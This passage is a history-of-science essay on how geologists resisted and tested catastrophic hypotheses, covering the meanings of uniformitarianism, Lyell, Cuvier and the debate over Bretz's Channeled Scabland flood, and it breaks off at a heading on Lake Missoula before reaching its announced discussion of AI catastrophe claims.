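# Catastrophic hypotheses in geology: how they were resisted, tested and vindicated, and what they imply for claims of AI catastrophe

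## What do uniformitarianism and catastrophism mean?

A catastrophic hypothesis in geology attributes something, such as a canyon, a crater or the extinction of a whole group of animals, to a sudden, violent event. Geologists have sometimes been slow to accept such hypotheses. For about forty years they resisted the idea that enormous floods had scoured eastern Washington State during the last Ice Age, and through the 1980s they argued over whether an asteroid had struck the Earth at the end of the Cretaceous, 66 million years ago. Geologists now accept both the floods and the impact. Other catastrophic hypotheses failed, and fewer people remember them. Writers who warn of unprecedented dangers, recently including those from artificial intelligence, often cite the successes as proof that experts dismiss catastrophes too readily. Judging that argument requires knowing what the resisting geologists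 believed. The usual answer is "uniformitarianism", but the word has at least four meanings, and nearly every catastrophist would have accepted one of them too.

### The two parties

Geologists of the early nineteenth century had to explain vertical strata, mountain chains, and fossils of animals that nobody had seen alive. Many concluded that the causes responsible had stopped acting. William Whewell, a Cambridge polymath and historian of science, explained that the forces that had lifted the Pyrenees, the Alps and the Andes seemed to them quite unlike any now at work, and that the fossils changed so completely from one formation to the next that a new creation seemed to have come between. Charles Lyell argued in his *Principles of Geology* (1830–33) that causes still in operation could have produced these features, given enough time.

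Whewell named the two parties in 1832, in an anonymous review of Lyell's second volume, which Romano (2015) quotes in *Reviewing the term uniformitarianism in modern Earth sciences*. The "Uniformitarians" thought that changes in the Earth had been, on a long average, uniform in intensity. Their opponents, the "Catastrophists", thought there had been "epochs of paroxysmal and catastrophic action" with quieter times between.

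Lyell accepted that catastrophes happen. By his rule, as the historian of science Hooykaas summarises it, a geologist could invoke past catastrophes so long as they were no more frequent or widespread than those expected in the future. Lyell denied that the planet's great structures, its mountain ranges and basins, came mainly from short bouts of worldwide convulsion. Romano concludes that a single meteorite impact or giant flood does not refute uniformitarianism in Whewell's sense. Refuting it would require evidence of brief periods in which many upheavals remade the globe. The Washington floods are therefore a much greater problem for Lyell's stricter followers than for the doctrine Whewell named.

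The meaning of "catastrophism" has also changed. Today it usually means the view that rare, sudden and violent events did much to shape the Earth. In the nineteenth century it often meant the stronger view that present causes could not fully explain the Earth's features, so geologists had to invoke others that differed in kind and energy. Some supporters, including the Cambridge geologist Adam Sedgwick, thought that geological forces in general had weakened as the planet cooled. An asteroid impact fits the modern definition but fits the older one badly, because asteroids obey ordinary mechanics and small ones still fall.

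Gradualism and actualism are often used in place of uniformitarianism. Gradualism is the view that large geological changes are the sum of many small ones. Actualism is the practice of interpreting the past by comparison with processes that can be observed today. "Actual" here means "present", like the French *actuel*. According to *Actualism and Uniformitarianism* (Dresow 2023), the Swiss geologist Jean-André de Luc coined "actual cause" for a cause demonstrably at work now. Some twentieth-century authors broadened "actualism" to include the constancy of natural laws, which unfortunately blurs a useful distinction, because an actualist in the older sense need not be a gradualist. For example, someone who studies the sand left by a recent tsunami in order to recognise an ancient one is using actualism to study a catastrophe.

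### Four uniformities

In 1972 the historian Martin Rudwick distinguished four claims that Lyell's *Principles* had grouped under the word "uniformity". The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould took up the list in a 1987 book. The example of a river valley shows how the four claims differ.

| Uniformity of | The claim | For a river valley | Standing today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Natural laws are the same at all times and places | Water obeyed the same physics then as now | All sciences assume it |
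| Process | The processes that we can observe today also made the ancient rocks | Running water cut ancient valleys too | True of many processes, not of all |
| Rate | Change has always been slow and steady | Ancient rivers cut about as fast as modern ones | False as a general claim |
| State | The Earth has changed without going in any direction | The world has always had much the same mix of valleys, plains and mountains | False |

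A person can accept the first claim and reject all the others. For example, rivers flood even though the laws of gravity and friction do not vary. The second claim can be false even if the first is true, because the same laws give different results when materials and conditions differ. Romano points to the appearance of life, which changed the atmosphere and the way sediments form, so that some of today's processes had no counterpart on the early Earth. Even Lyell partly gave up the fourth claim. In a late edition of his book, he accepted that living things evolve but still held that the rocks were in a steady state.

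Gould thought that Lyell had "pulled a fast one" by calling all four claims uniformity, which made it seem that a reader who granted constant laws, as any scientist must, had also granted constant rates. Dresow (2026), in *Lyell, interrupted*, replies that Lyell's more able contemporaries saw the difference and said so. But the word did come to carry all four senses. Romano blames equivocation for much of the later confusion and wants geologists to learn the distinctions at university. Dresow's *Uniformitarianism Re-Examined, or the Present is the Key to the Past* (2023) puts less blame on the vocabulary and traces the debates to legitimate disagreements about substantive questions. Both can be right, since geologists who use the terms in the same way may still disagree about how fast a canyon formed.

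### Gould's verdict of 1965

Gould had already proposed a simpler division in "Is Uniformitarianism Necessary?" (1965). He defined substantive uniformitarianism as the testable claim that geological rates and conditions have stayed roughly the same through time, and methodological uniformitarianism as the working assumption that the laws of nature are the same at all times and places. He judged the claim false and the assumption unnecessary.

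The substantive claim is false because the rocks contradict it, and Gould added that it had done harm, because geologists who took steady rates for granted were slow to frame other hypotheses even where the evidence called for them. *Why I Am a Presentist* (Oreskes, 2013) argues that even if small changes, added up over a very long time, could have produced the record we see, this does not show that they did. Only evidence of sudden or gradual change can decide the matter. Oreskes, a historian of science who trained as a geologist, holds that a sensible starting assumption hardened into a "fear and loathing of catastrophes", above all among North American geologists in roughly the first half of the twentieth century. She also cautions against exaggerating how long this lasted. When she was a student in the 1970s, none of her professors denied that there had been catastrophic earthquakes and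 eruptions, or large meteorite impacts.

Gould called the assumption of constant natural laws superfluous for a different reason, which is that every science depends on it. No experiment or observation could tell us about any other time or place unless the same laws held there. Chemists rely on this as much as geologists do, and they have no special name for it. Gould thought that saying geology assumes constant laws amounted to saying that geology is a science, which nobody needed to be told by 1965. The philosopher Nelson Goodman was harsher and called the thesis that some laws hold for all time an empty truism. His view is understandable, because if a supposed law turned out to have failed in the Cretaceous, physicists would conclude that it had never been a law and would look for a deeper one that held then as well as now.

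Almost a century earlier, the biologist T. H. Huxley had used a clock to illustrate how constant laws can produce sudden events. In *Geological Reform*, an address to the Geological Society of London, Huxley (1869) treated the clock's ticking as a model of uniform action and its striking as a catastrophe, in his sense of the word. A clockmaker could arrange for the hammer to set off a barrel of gunpowder or release a deluge of water. The clock might even strike at irregular intervals, never twice with the same force. The same steady machinery would still produce all of this, and there might be "two schools of clock-theorists, one studying the hammer and the other the pendulum".

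Huxley's clock analogy can be extended. Someone who listens to a clock only from five past the hour until five to the next hears nothing but ticking, and may conclude that clocks only tick. Geologists have watched the Earth with any care for only a few centuries, so they have very probably not seen a process that occurs once in ten thousand years, or once in a hundred million. They can still find the mechanism that causes such events, or look for traces of earlier ones.

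Huxley gave both schools some credit. The catastrophists had kept alive the idea that the Earth once had a different form and stronger forces. The uniformitarians had shown how much small causes can do over long periods, and had made geologists exhaust the known causes before turning to unknown ones. Trying known causes first is a good habit, but geologists still have to find out from the rocks how uniform the past was, and Whewell had seen how the habit could be abused. He wrote that if the rocks indicate that a mountain chain tilted suddenly, a geologist who invokes ten thousand earthquakes to tilt it gradually cannot justify this by a duty to try known causes first.

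### A thesis about laws, or a way of working?

Gould's 1965 division of uniformitarianism into substantive and methodological halves omits one of the four uniformities on the later list. The substantive half covers rate and state, and the methodological half covers law, but neither covers uniformity of process, the rule of explaining old rocks by processes seen at work today. Oreskes objects to this omission. She says that belief in constant laws is a claim about the world, not a method. Twentieth-century geologists used methodological uniformitarianism to mean practical advice for doing geology, which was "to go outside and look". Laboratories could not reproduce geological forces at their true scale, and broad theorising was likely to miss much of what the Earth contained, so geologists went to places where a process was running and compared its products with the remains of the past.

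Dresow takes the same view and explains the role of constant laws. A geologist sees water leave ripples on the shore of a lake, finds similar ripples in an ancient sandstone, and infers that moving water made those too. The comparison is justified because the same laws of fluid motion governed both. But many other sciences also depend on constant laws, and their constancy does not tell a geologist how to interpret a sandstone. On this account, Gould mistook something the method presupposes for the method itself. This reading has older support from the American geologist William Morris Davis, who in 1895 declined to treat uniformitarianism as a rigid limit on past rates and described it as "a rational association of observed effects with competent causes", that is, causes able to produce the effects in question.

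The objection seems right as an account of what geologists did. The claim about steady rates is still false, but the objection changes the explanation of how a community of careful geologists could miss a catastrophe. They need not have believed that rates never vary. Their method was to compare the past with processes seen today, and nobody has watched a ten-kilometre asteroid hit the ground. When there is no present-day example, a good actualist may turn to the nearest familiar process and make an honest mistake.

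The philosopher Meghan Page described a partial remedy in a 2021 paper, to which Dresow was replying. She observed that researchers can also reason in the other direction, using the past to test the present. They take a regularity they observe now, reconstruct how the same system behaved under very different conditions long ago, and see whether the regularity held. One of her examples is the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, a large system of ocean currents. Reconstructions of its past behaviour have led scientists to suspect that it is unstable, though modern measurements alone might suggest that it is stable.

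Page calls this project "methodological actualism" and ties it to the assumption that natural laws are constant. Dresow accepts the project but rejects the link to constant laws. Geologists who simply projected present rates backwards also assumed constant laws, so the assumption cannot explain why others checked whether the projection was safe. He prefers to treat the checking as a practice in its own right that corrects the tendency of simple comparison to go too far. He still accepts Page's main conclusions that geologists produce knowledge of natural regularities as well as borrowing it, that they routinely use the past to test how stable present processes are, and that the present is not always the key to the past. This matters a good deal for rare events, because a few centuries of observation are a poor sample of what the Earth can do, and the rock record, though patchy, covers far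 more time.

### What "vindicated" can mean

When people say that geologists vindicated a catastrophic hypothesis, they may mean that the event happened, that the proposed mechanism caused it, or that it had the effects its proponents claimed. A hypothesis can be right about one of these and wrong about another. In the case of the Washington floods, one geologist might accept that a vast body of water crossed the region without knowing where it came from. Another might accept both the flood and its cause, the sudden draining of a lake dammed by a glacier, but still think that ordinary rivers had already cut many of the channels.

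Whether an asteroid struck the Earth is likewise a separate question from how many extinctions it caused. Most scientists agree, Romano reports, that a giant body from space hit the Earth at the K–Pg boundary, the rock level that marks the end of the Cretaceous, and left the Chicxulub crater in Mexico. Scientists have disputed what share of the extinctions the impact directly caused. A person who says that the impact hypothesis "won" may be reporting the agreement or taking a side in the dispute.

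The claims also need different evidence. A trace in the rock, meaning any physical evidence that a past event left behind, can establish that something sudden occurred. To establish the mechanism, geologists need a cause that was powerful enough and in the right place at the right time. To establish the effects, they need close dating and some reason to think that nothing else would have done the same damage. Even a smoking gun, a trace that one hypothesis explains far better than its rivals do, may settle only one of these claims. For example, gravels can show that a flood happened without showing where the water came from.

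## How did Lyell prevail, and was there ever a uniformitarian consensus?

As early as 1812 the French anatomist Georges Cuvier argued that sudden "revolutions" had several times overwhelmed the land and killed its animals, but he declined to guess what had caused them. Rudwick (1997), in *Georges Cuvier, Fossil Bones, and Geological Catastrophes*, thinks this was the right approach, because in a historical science people must establish from an event's effects that it happened before they look for its cause. Charles Lyell's success in the 1830s was smaller than in the usual story, in which he defeated Cuvier's school and founded a gradualist orthodoxy that lasted until about 1980. In the early twentieth century his doctrine was out of favour in both America and continental Europe.

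### Extinct animals and broken strata

Cuvier had to show that species die out at all. An unfamiliar fossil shell is weak evidence of extinction, because the animal may still live in the deep sea. A French expedition had recently brought back from Australia a living *Trigonia*, a shellfish that naturalists had known only from old rocks. Large land animals are harder to overlook, but critics said that mammoths might still roam the unexplored interiors of the continents. Cuvier answered that people had lived around the edges of those continents long enough to hear of any large beast inland. He also went through the real and apparently mythical animals described by ancient authors and matched each to a living species. Since nobody in recorded history seemed to have met a mammoth, he thought it very unlikely that any survived.

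Cuvier's colleague Jean-Baptiste Lamarck offered another explanation, that the fossil species had slowly turned into living ones. Cuvier replied with mummified animals from Egypt. An ibis several thousand years old did not differ from a modern one, and he saw no reason to suppose that a longer period would produce a change that had not even begun in a shorter one. Lamarck thought the mummies showed only that change was very slow. Cuvier was wrong because he projected a short record of stability onto an enormously longer past. Lyell is more often accused of that mistake, but a catastrophist could make it too.

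Extinction need not be sudden. As evidence of sudden change, Cuvier pointed to carcasses that northern ice had preserved with the flesh still on them, and to the strata around Paris, which he had studied with the mineralogist Alexandre Brongniart. Sea and dry land seemed to have changed places there several times. He concluded that the latest revolution, only a few thousand years ago, had turned sea floors into continents and continents into sea floors. No force now at work seemed to him capable of this. Rudwick finds the reasoning somewhat circular, since the suddenness of the events was what was in question. Lyell eventually addressed the same weakness by comparing the rock record to a book with many pages missing, so that a slow change might look abrupt wherever the pages that described it were gone.

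Cuvier's reputation as a defender of Genesis comes mostly from Robert Jameson, an Edinburgh professor who published an English edition of Cuvier's essay in 1813 with his own prefaces and notes. Rudwick blames these additions for the belief that Cuvier built his theory to support the biblical Flood. Cuvier did think the Flood story was a faint memory of the last geological revolution, but he gave Genesis no more scientific authority than the traditions of India and China, and he relied on a leading German biblical critic for its date. His own date for the last revolution was also defensible, since much of his physical evidence still held when later geologists put the end of the last Ice Age only a few thousand years back.

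### Buckland's flood

William Buckland, who taught Lyell at Oxford, did use the Bible in his geology. In 1823 he interpreted the "diluvial" deposits, the loose gravel and clay that lie above the solid rock across much of the English Midlands, as relics of Noah's flood. By 1830, according to Chancellor, in *Charles Lyell's Principles of Geology*, very few geologists accepted this theory, and in the 1840s geologists reinterpreted the deposits as the work of glaciers.

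Adam Sedgwick, the Cambridge geologist, publicly gave up the flood theory in February 1831, when he read what he called his recantation in his last address as president of the Geological Society of London. Ptak (2016) reprints the passage, in which Sedgwick called the theory a "philosophic heresy" that he had believed and done his best to spread. He also explained the error, in lines that the theologian John Pye Smith copied into a book of 1840. Geologists had scripture's record of a deluge and gravels that looked like a deluge's work. With that event already in mind, they took this "double testimony" as grounds for grouping a long succession of different deposits, none of which they properly understood, under one name.

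Sedgwick, a clergyman, already wanted scripture kept out of geology before Lyell's *Principles* appeared. In his address of February 1830, months before the first volume was published, he attacked a book by Andrew Ure that claimed to reconcile geology with sacred history, calling it a "monument of folly". He said that looking for natural science in the records of mankind's moral destiny was as unwise as looking for moral rules among the laws of chemistry.

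### The case in the *Principles*

Lyell's book ran to about 1,300 pages in three volumes. Chancellor describes its plan as an attempt to meet Newton's standard of a "true cause", which requires an explanation to use causes known to exist and strong enough to produce the effect. Lyell therefore surveyed causes at work today in the first two volumes, from rivers and volcanoes to the spread of plants and animals, and used them to explain the rocks in the third.

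Lyell's favourite example was a Roman ruin at Pozzuoli, near Naples, then known as the Temple of Serapis. Its standing columns are about 12 metres tall. The lowest 4 metres were smooth, but marine molluscs had bored into the next 3 metres. Lyell inferred that the ground had sunk until the sea reached the top of the bored section, while volcanic debris protected the stone below it, and that the ground had then risen again. This had all happened within sixteen centuries, and gently enough to leave the columns upright. He added historical accounts of earthquakes, such as those in Calabria in 1783 and the one in Chile in 1822, which had reportedly raised the land. If one earthquake lifts a coast a little, thousands of them over a long enough time could lift a mountain range.

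Few geologists objected to this as a method. James Hutton and John Playfair had reasoned from present causes a generation before, and most of Lyell's colleagues did so too. Lyell differed from them over how strongly those causes had acted in the past. He wrote to Roderick Murchison in 1829 that the causes now acting were the only ones that had ever acted, and always with the same energy. Chancellor, drawing on Lyell's private notebooks, traces this stubbornness partly to a fear of evolution. If the fossils showed progress from fish to mammals, humans might be the next step in the series, so Lyell denied the progress and rashly predicted that mammals would turn up in greater numbers in older and older rocks.

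Lyell also mocked reports by Linnaeus and others that the land around the Baltic was rising out of the sea. Earthquakes were his mechanism for raising land, and he knew of none there, so he let the lack of a known mechanism count against good observations. A few years later he went to look and had to admit that the land was rising. It is rebounding because the ice sheet that once weighed it down has melted, a cause that nobody had yet proposed.

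Breyer (2004), in *Charles Lyell, Geologic Change and "Causes Now in Operation"*, reads the doctrine more charitably, arguing that Lyell did not confuse a rule of method with a fact about the Earth. In this reading, Lyell followed the astronomer John Herschel's philosophy of science and treated uniform intensity as something a geologist must assume before reasoning about the past. He could still accept large floods, and he allowed for a deluge if Lake Erie suddenly drained. Breyer may well be right about what Lyell intended, but an assumption adopted for the sake of method can still be false, and this one made certain kinds of evidence hard to recognize.

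### Comets, ghosts and gentlemen

Lyell opened the *Principles* with a long, partisan history of geology. In an early state of society, he wrote, people regard eclipses, earthquakes, floods and comets as prodigies, and blame other puzzling events on demons, ghosts and witches. As knowledge grows, they learn that fixed laws govern all these events. This clearly implied that anyone who still explained rocks by extraordinary convulsions was behind the times. Chancellor calls the history highly polemical and says it tied the catastrophists to an outmoded "scriptural" geology, which was unfair to Cuvier and would soon be unfair to Sedgwick.

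Lyell was objecting to theories that people had actually proposed. William Whiston, who held Newton's old chair at Cambridge, had proposed in 1696 that God sent a comet to strike the Earth, cracking the crust and releasing the waters of the Flood, while vapour from the comet's tail fell as rain. Rampino (2017), in *Reexamining Lyell's Laws*, grants that Lyell feared a return to such speculation and wanted geologists to stay with processes they could study and test. Because nobody in 1830 could have tested a comet impact, the rule against invoking one was reasonable then, and it became a handicap only when people forgot the reason for it.

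Lyell also used his history of geology to claim that only some people had the right to speak on the subject. He trained as a lawyer and had private means, so he was a "professional" only in a loose sense, but he wrote as a gentleman expert whose fieldwork on Etna and elsewhere qualified him to explain the Earth to educated readers. On this view, knowing scripture or having a grand theory of the world's origin gave a person no standing in geology. The leading members of the Geological Society already acted this way, as Sedgwick's treatment of Ure shows. Lyell's history presented this standard as what made them scientists, and he counted his own disputed doctrine as part of the same progress.

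### What the critics granted

Sedgwick warmly praised the first volume but rejected its main thesis in the same speech in which he recanted the biblical flood. He said Lyell had confused the unchanging laws of matter with the changing results of their combination. Constant laws do not guarantee that human beings have seen every combination nature can produce. He thought that anyone who assumed they had was letting "the poverty of our own knowledge" set the limits of nature.

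Giving up Noah's flood and accepting Lyell were separate decisions. One of the most senior geologists in Britain gave up the flood and rejected Lyell's view on the same afternoon. Murchison's position was much the same. As late as 1854 he declared himself Lyell's follower in reasoning from the present to the past, but still maintained that causes "of much greater intensity" than any in human experience had acted at intervals. In the review that gave the uniformitarians and catastrophists their names, William Whewell implied that Lyell was almost the only uniformitarian. Most geologists thought the fossils plainly showed a history with a direction.

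Lyell's appeal to long ages also had a weakness that his critics did not fully exploit. He argued that small changes add up over long periods. Rampino points out that long periods also make rare large events almost certain, since bigger earthquakes, eruptions and meteorite impacts happen less often than smaller ones. If some kind of disaster has one chance in a million of happening in any year, the odds are about 5,000 to 1 against its happening in two centuries of careful observation, but we should expect it about ten times in ten million years.

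These replies count heavily against Gould's charge that Lyell won by a trick, passing off the dubious claim that rates are constant as part of the claim that natural laws are constant. Sedgwick had noticed the difference within a year. The method that prevailed was one Lyell and his critics already shared, but he supplied far more examples of it than anyone before him, in a book that educated people enjoyed. Charles Darwin, an exceptionally influential reader, took the first volume on the *Beagle*, counted himself a Lyellian, and built the *Origin of Species* on long ages of small change. But even he rejected part of Lyell's theory of climate, in a notebook of 1835.

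### Out of favour

Dresow read what leading geologists wrote between Lyell's death in 1875 and the Second World War, and found that it didn't fit the history many geologists would recognise. In that history, as Rampino tells it, gradualism has been geology's accepted doctrine for two centuries, and textbooks passed it down until the asteroid hypothesis of 1980 called it into question.

By the end of Lyell's life, the dispute between uniformitarians and catastrophists had largely ended. T. H. Huxley had already named a third position, "Evolutionism", which would keep what was sound in both schools and study how the Earth developed as a whole. The main problem by then was how mountains form, and Lyell had little to offer on it. In the Alps, geologists were finding huge sheets of rock folded and pushed over one another, while Lyell's followers thought mainly in terms of vertical movement. Eduard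 Suess, the leading theorist in Europe, stretched the idea of uniform change to include massive floods and great movements of the crust that nobody could observe in the present. James Dwight Dana, his American counterpart, compared the Earth's history to the growth of an animal from a germ. Histories of geology from the early twentieth century treated Lyell as important but not pivotal, and did not describe the 1830s as a war between two schools.

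After Dana, the dominant figure in American geology was Thomas Chamberlin of the University of Chicago, whose theory was called periodic diastrophism. Diastrophism is large-scale movement of the Earth's crust. Dresow traces the theory's history in *the great heart of nature beats*. Chamberlin thought the crust periodically gave way as the planet shrank. Each time, the continents rose, shallow seas drained off their margins, and the climate turned colder and drier. Erosion then wore the land down over a long quiet interval and spread the debris around the coasts, until warm, shallow seas could flood the continents again. Sea creatures multiplied while these seas were broad and died out when the seas shrank. Chamberlin thought the movements happened worldwide and simultaneously, so he used them to divide geological time into periods.

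His followers took the idea further. The Yale palaeontologist Richard Swann Lull traced the origin of reptiles and of warm blood to these upheavals, and wrote that "the great heart of nature beats". When Francis Shepard attacked the theory in 1923, he conceded that American geologists generally accepted it and that most textbook authors described great disturbances all over the world at the end of the Cretaceous. Edward Berry, a convinced uniformitarian, published a protest in 1929 under the title "Shall we return to cataclysmal geology?" He did not expect a single protest to shake "such a firmly established tradition", by which he meant Chamberlin's. His complaint suggests that uniformitarianism was not the ruling orthodoxy at the time.

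The theory had other critics, and evidence kept growing that crustal movements were not simultaneous around the world. Yet in 1952 Lloyd Henbest still called the theory the "prevailing concept" in American geology. Dresow at first suspected that Henbest was exaggerating, but came to think the description was defensible for a looser version of the theory, in which only the greatest upheavals, those between the major eras, were worldwide.

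This is a particular problem for Rampino, who believes that impacts, eruptions and mountain-building follow a cycle of about 30 million years. He says that geologists noticed signs of such a rhythm early in the twentieth century but were too influenced by Lyell to pay attention. Many may have ignored the 30-million-year figure, but they can hardly have ignored the idea of a rhythm when most of their textbooks taught it. Evidence from the rocks later counted against Chamberlin's version, so in this case the establishment believed in great periodic revolutions and was wrong.

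Lyell's reputation began to recover in the 1940s, when some geologists started what Dresow calls a "back to Lyell" movement. Dresow argues that this revival also attached the word "uniformitarianism" to the constancy of natural laws, which no party had disputed in Lyell's day. Gould, born in 1941, learned geology after the revival, and he and others of his generation probably mistook a fairly new orthodoxy for one that had stood since the 1830s.

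### American geology in 1923

Lyell's doctrine of constant intensity was no longer orthodoxy among American geologists in the 1920s, when the Chicago geologist J Harlen Bretz proposed that a giant flood had scoured eastern Washington. It therefore can't be the "uniformitarian orthodoxy" that popular accounts often say he met. Bretz worked at Chamberlin's university, and one of his two long 1923 papers on the region appeared in the *Journal of Geology*, which Chamberlin had edited until the year before. Shepard's attack on periodic diastrophism, in which he admitted that most American geologists believed in the theory, ended only a few pages earlier in the same volume.

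A narrower version of the claim may still be true. In Chamberlin's revolutions, continents rose and mountains grew over immense spans of time, so a geologist could believe in them and still assume that ordinary streams, given long enough, had cut every valley. Dresow's evidence comes mainly from theorists writing about mountains, fossils and the divisions of geological time, so we can learn little from it about how field geologists explained canyons. Naomi Oreskes finds a "fear and loathing of catastrophes" that was strongest among North American geologists in these same decades, but they could have felt this without any loyalty to Lyell.

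Lyell's authority was also no reason to reject the kind of flood Bretz proposed, since Lyell himself had allowed for a deluge from Lake Erie. In 1830 Sedgwick and Murchison, who were on the other side of the argument, reported traces of burst lakes in the upland valleys of Bavaria and concluded that the bursts had enlarged the valleys. Lyell's revival came too late to shape the first response to Bretz, though it may have strengthened the resistance that continued into the 1950s.

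## Why did geologists resist Bretz's flood for forty years?

The geologists who rejected J Harlen Bretz's flood in the 1920s had a very good reason. He could not say where the water had come from. By 1930 he could, but most of them went on rejecting the flood for another twenty years or more. This delay is harder to explain than their early caution, especially since the most serious critic had spent four summers in the field.

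### The scablands

Eastern Washington is a plateau of basalt, a dark volcanic rock, mostly covered by rolling hills of windblown silt called loess. Long strips of the plateau have lost this cover, and the bare rock there forms a maze of channels, knobs and basins. Local people call this terrain scabland, and it covers about 5,000 square kilometres. *The Channeled Scablands of the Columbia Plateau* (Bretz, 1923) listed twenty-one facts about it that any explanation had to fit.

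The dry waterfalls are the most spectacular feature. At Dry Falls, in the Grand Coulee canyon, a cliff about 120 metres high has plunge pools at its foot, but no river flows over it. The group of cataracts there is 5.6 kilometres wide, according to *Ice Age Floods*, a 2021 National Park Service brochure.

The ridges between the valleys are better evidence of a flood. A river normally stays in its valley, but here water had filled one valley to the brim, spilled into the next and cut a channel through the ridge between them. Scabland channels reach the Snake and Columbia rivers at nine places, only three of which had drained the plateau before. The Quincy Basin, a broad hollow in the west of the plateau, has four outlets with floors at about the same height. A single river that moved from outlet to outlet as it cut downwards would have left them at different heights, so all four probably ran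 at the same time, which required the whole basin to be full.

Hills of basalt gravel, some more than 30 metres high, stand in the channels, often on the downstream side of rock knobs. Bretz interpreted them as bars, the banks of sediment that a current builds on its bed. A bar forms under water, so the water must have been deeper than the bar is tall. The scabland also has isolated hills of loess with steep sides and sharp prows that point upstream.

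Since the 1880s, most geologists had accepted that a glacier once blocked the Columbia and sent it down the Grand Coulee. So by 1923 most already agreed that glacial water had cut the coulee and eroded it deeply. Bretz disagreed with them about how much water had come at once and how quickly it had gone.

### The test of 1925

Bretz was teaching science at a Seattle high school when, around 1909, he noticed that a new government map showed a huge dry waterfall with no river leading to it. He asked geologists at the University of Washington about it and got no satisfactory answer. He took a doctorate at Chicago in 1913, soon joined the faculty there, and in 1922 began taking advanced students to the Columbia Plateau each summer. In his first scabland paper, he described great glacial streams and avoided any talk of catastrophe. In the second, published in the *Journal of Geology* late in 1923,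 he ended by calling the flood "a debacle which swept the Columbia Plateau". He confessed that each new tract of scabland amazed him again, and he expected his readers to have doubts.

Baker explains in *J Harlen Bretz and the Cataclysmic Late Pleistocene Mega-Flooding Origin* that Bretz had recently gained tenure, and that an editor's death had opened a place for him on the journal's editorial board. He could therefore approve this paper himself. A sceptical referee might well have held it up, which would have been a loss even if the flood had turned out to be wrong, because the paper contained a good deal of careful mapping.

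The scabland channels all drain into the Snake and the Columbia, so any flood on the plateau must have continued down those valleys. Bretz called this a "crucial test" and said that his hypothesis was wrong if the valleys held no evidence of great flooding (Baker 2008, *The Spokane Flood debates*).

Bretz (1925) reported in *The Spokane Flood Beyond the Channeled Scablands* that the Snake's canyon looks ordinary for about 160 kilometres upstream of the scabland channels. Its gravel terraces there stand no more than 15 metres above the river, and less than half of their gravel is local basalt. But starting a few kilometres upstream of the mouth of the Palouse River, where the largest scabland tract comes in, a terrace 45 to 80 metres high lines the north side, and nearly all its gravel is basalt. Its sloping layers dip upstream, and its pebbles get smaller in the same direction. The current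 that deposited them had therefore come from the scablands and run up the valley, against the flow of the Snake.

Farther down, at Wallula Gap, where all the water had to pass through one narrow opening, Bretz put the flood's surface about 230 metres above the modern river. At Portland the surface was still more than 100 metres above the river, and the flood had left a gravel delta of about 500 square kilometres. The hypothesis passed a test it could have failed. Someone who explained the scablands by ordinary streams would have had no reason to expect that a current had carried gravel up the Snake.

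Bretz's colleague D. F. Higgins then estimated the flow through Wallula Gap with the Chezy equation, an old formula for the speed of water in a channel:

v = C√(RS)

Here v is the speed, S is the slope of the water surface, and C is a number that depends mostly on the roughness of the bed. R is the area of the water's cross-section divided by the length of bed and bank it touches. Deep rivers have a larger R and lose less speed to friction. Higgins calculated a speed of 5 to 6.5 metres a second. Multiplying this by the area of the cross-section gave nearly 2 million cubic metres a second, or about 160 cubic kilometres a day, roughly ten times the average flow of the Amazon. Bretz (1969), in *The Lake Missoula Floods and the Channeled Scabland*, called such figures "speculations", partly because nobody knew how deep the gap had been before the flood.

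### The Washington meeting

In 1925 Bretz supposed that the floodwater came from extraordinarily fast melting of the ice sheet to the north. By the end of 1926, after a summer looking for the source, he preferred volcanic eruptions beneath the ice, which do cause floods in Iceland. The source of the water was therefore the weakest part of his case when he addressed the Geological Society of Washington on 12 January 1927. Most of the audience came from the United States Geological Survey, and several had prepared replies.

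Baker records more specific objections than *National Geographic* (2017), which describes the meeting as a "beatdown" of a man who seemed to be leading geology back to biblical catastrophes.

| Speaker | Objection | How it has fared |
|---|---|---|
| W. C. Alden | Melting ice could not supply so much water, and the channels need not all have formed together | Right about melting, and partly right about the channels |
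| James Gilluly | Neither a warmer climate nor eruptions could produce such a discharge, and the work needed more time | Right about both proposed sources |
| G. R. Mansfield | Floodwater could not erode basalt so quickly | Wrong |
| Oscar Meinzer | The Columbia, swollen by meltwater, cut the channels one after another | Could explain the level outlets of the Quincy Basin only by a coincidence |
| Edwin McKnight | Several dry channels in the south do not require deep water | Bretz answered him from the gravel bars and the heights of the channels |

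Rough figures support Gilluly's objection. A cubic kilometre of basalt lava gives off enough heat as it cools to melt about fifteen cubic kilometres of ice. To melt ice as fast as the water flowed through Wallula Gap, a volcano would have had to erupt about ten cubic kilometres of lava a day. The great Laki eruption in Iceland, which began in 1783, produced about fifteen cubic kilometres in eight months. The meltwater could have collected first and then escaped all at once, but Bretz had found no reservoir.

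Mansfield was wrong because basalt cools into columns with cracks between them, so fast water can pull out whole blocks without having to grind the rock away. Bretz quoted an engineer's remark that basalt is "hard to drill but easy to blast". The USGS's *The Channeled Scablands of Eastern Washington* describes blocks more than nine metres across that the flood tore loose and carried off.

Meinzer knew from his own earlier work that the outlets of the Quincy Basin were at the same height. In his reply, he proposed that the river had cut them one at a time, at different heights, and that later movements of the Earth's crust had happened to bring them level. He evidently found this more plausible than the basin having filled with water.

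Alden had not visited the scablands, but at least two of the critics whose responses appeared in print had worked in the region. Meinzer had studied the groundwater of the Quincy valley, and McKnight (1927), in *The Spokane Flood*, mentions that he was mapping south of the Saddle Mountains in the summers of 1921 and 1922, before Bretz began his own scabland fieldwork. Popular accounts often claim instead that almost no one in the room had been to the scablands. Glaciers.us, for example, reports that only one of the published critics had.

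McKnight concentrated on Koontz Coulee and its neighbours, dry channels that open high above the present Columbia. He thought the river had once run at about their level and had since moved sideways and cut down. Bretz (1927), in a reply also called *The Spokane Flood*, pointed to gravel bars 30 to 45 metres high in the same valley, which a river drifting sideways would have destroyed. He also noted that water as shallow as McKnight assumed would never have reached Koontz Coulee. Its surface farther upstream would have stood only a little above 245 metres, while the entrance to the channels that fed the coulee is at about 275 metres.

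Bretz acknowledged that he might be wrong. He wrote that on one point perhaps neither he nor McKnight was right, and said he had proposed the flood "only after much hesitation". He asked for someone without a preconception to study the places where water had crossed the ridges, which McKnight had left out. In 1928 he added that geology was "plagued with extravagant ideas" and that his might be one of them. But he said his critics would have to show where he had observed or inferred wrongly.

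### Lake Missoula

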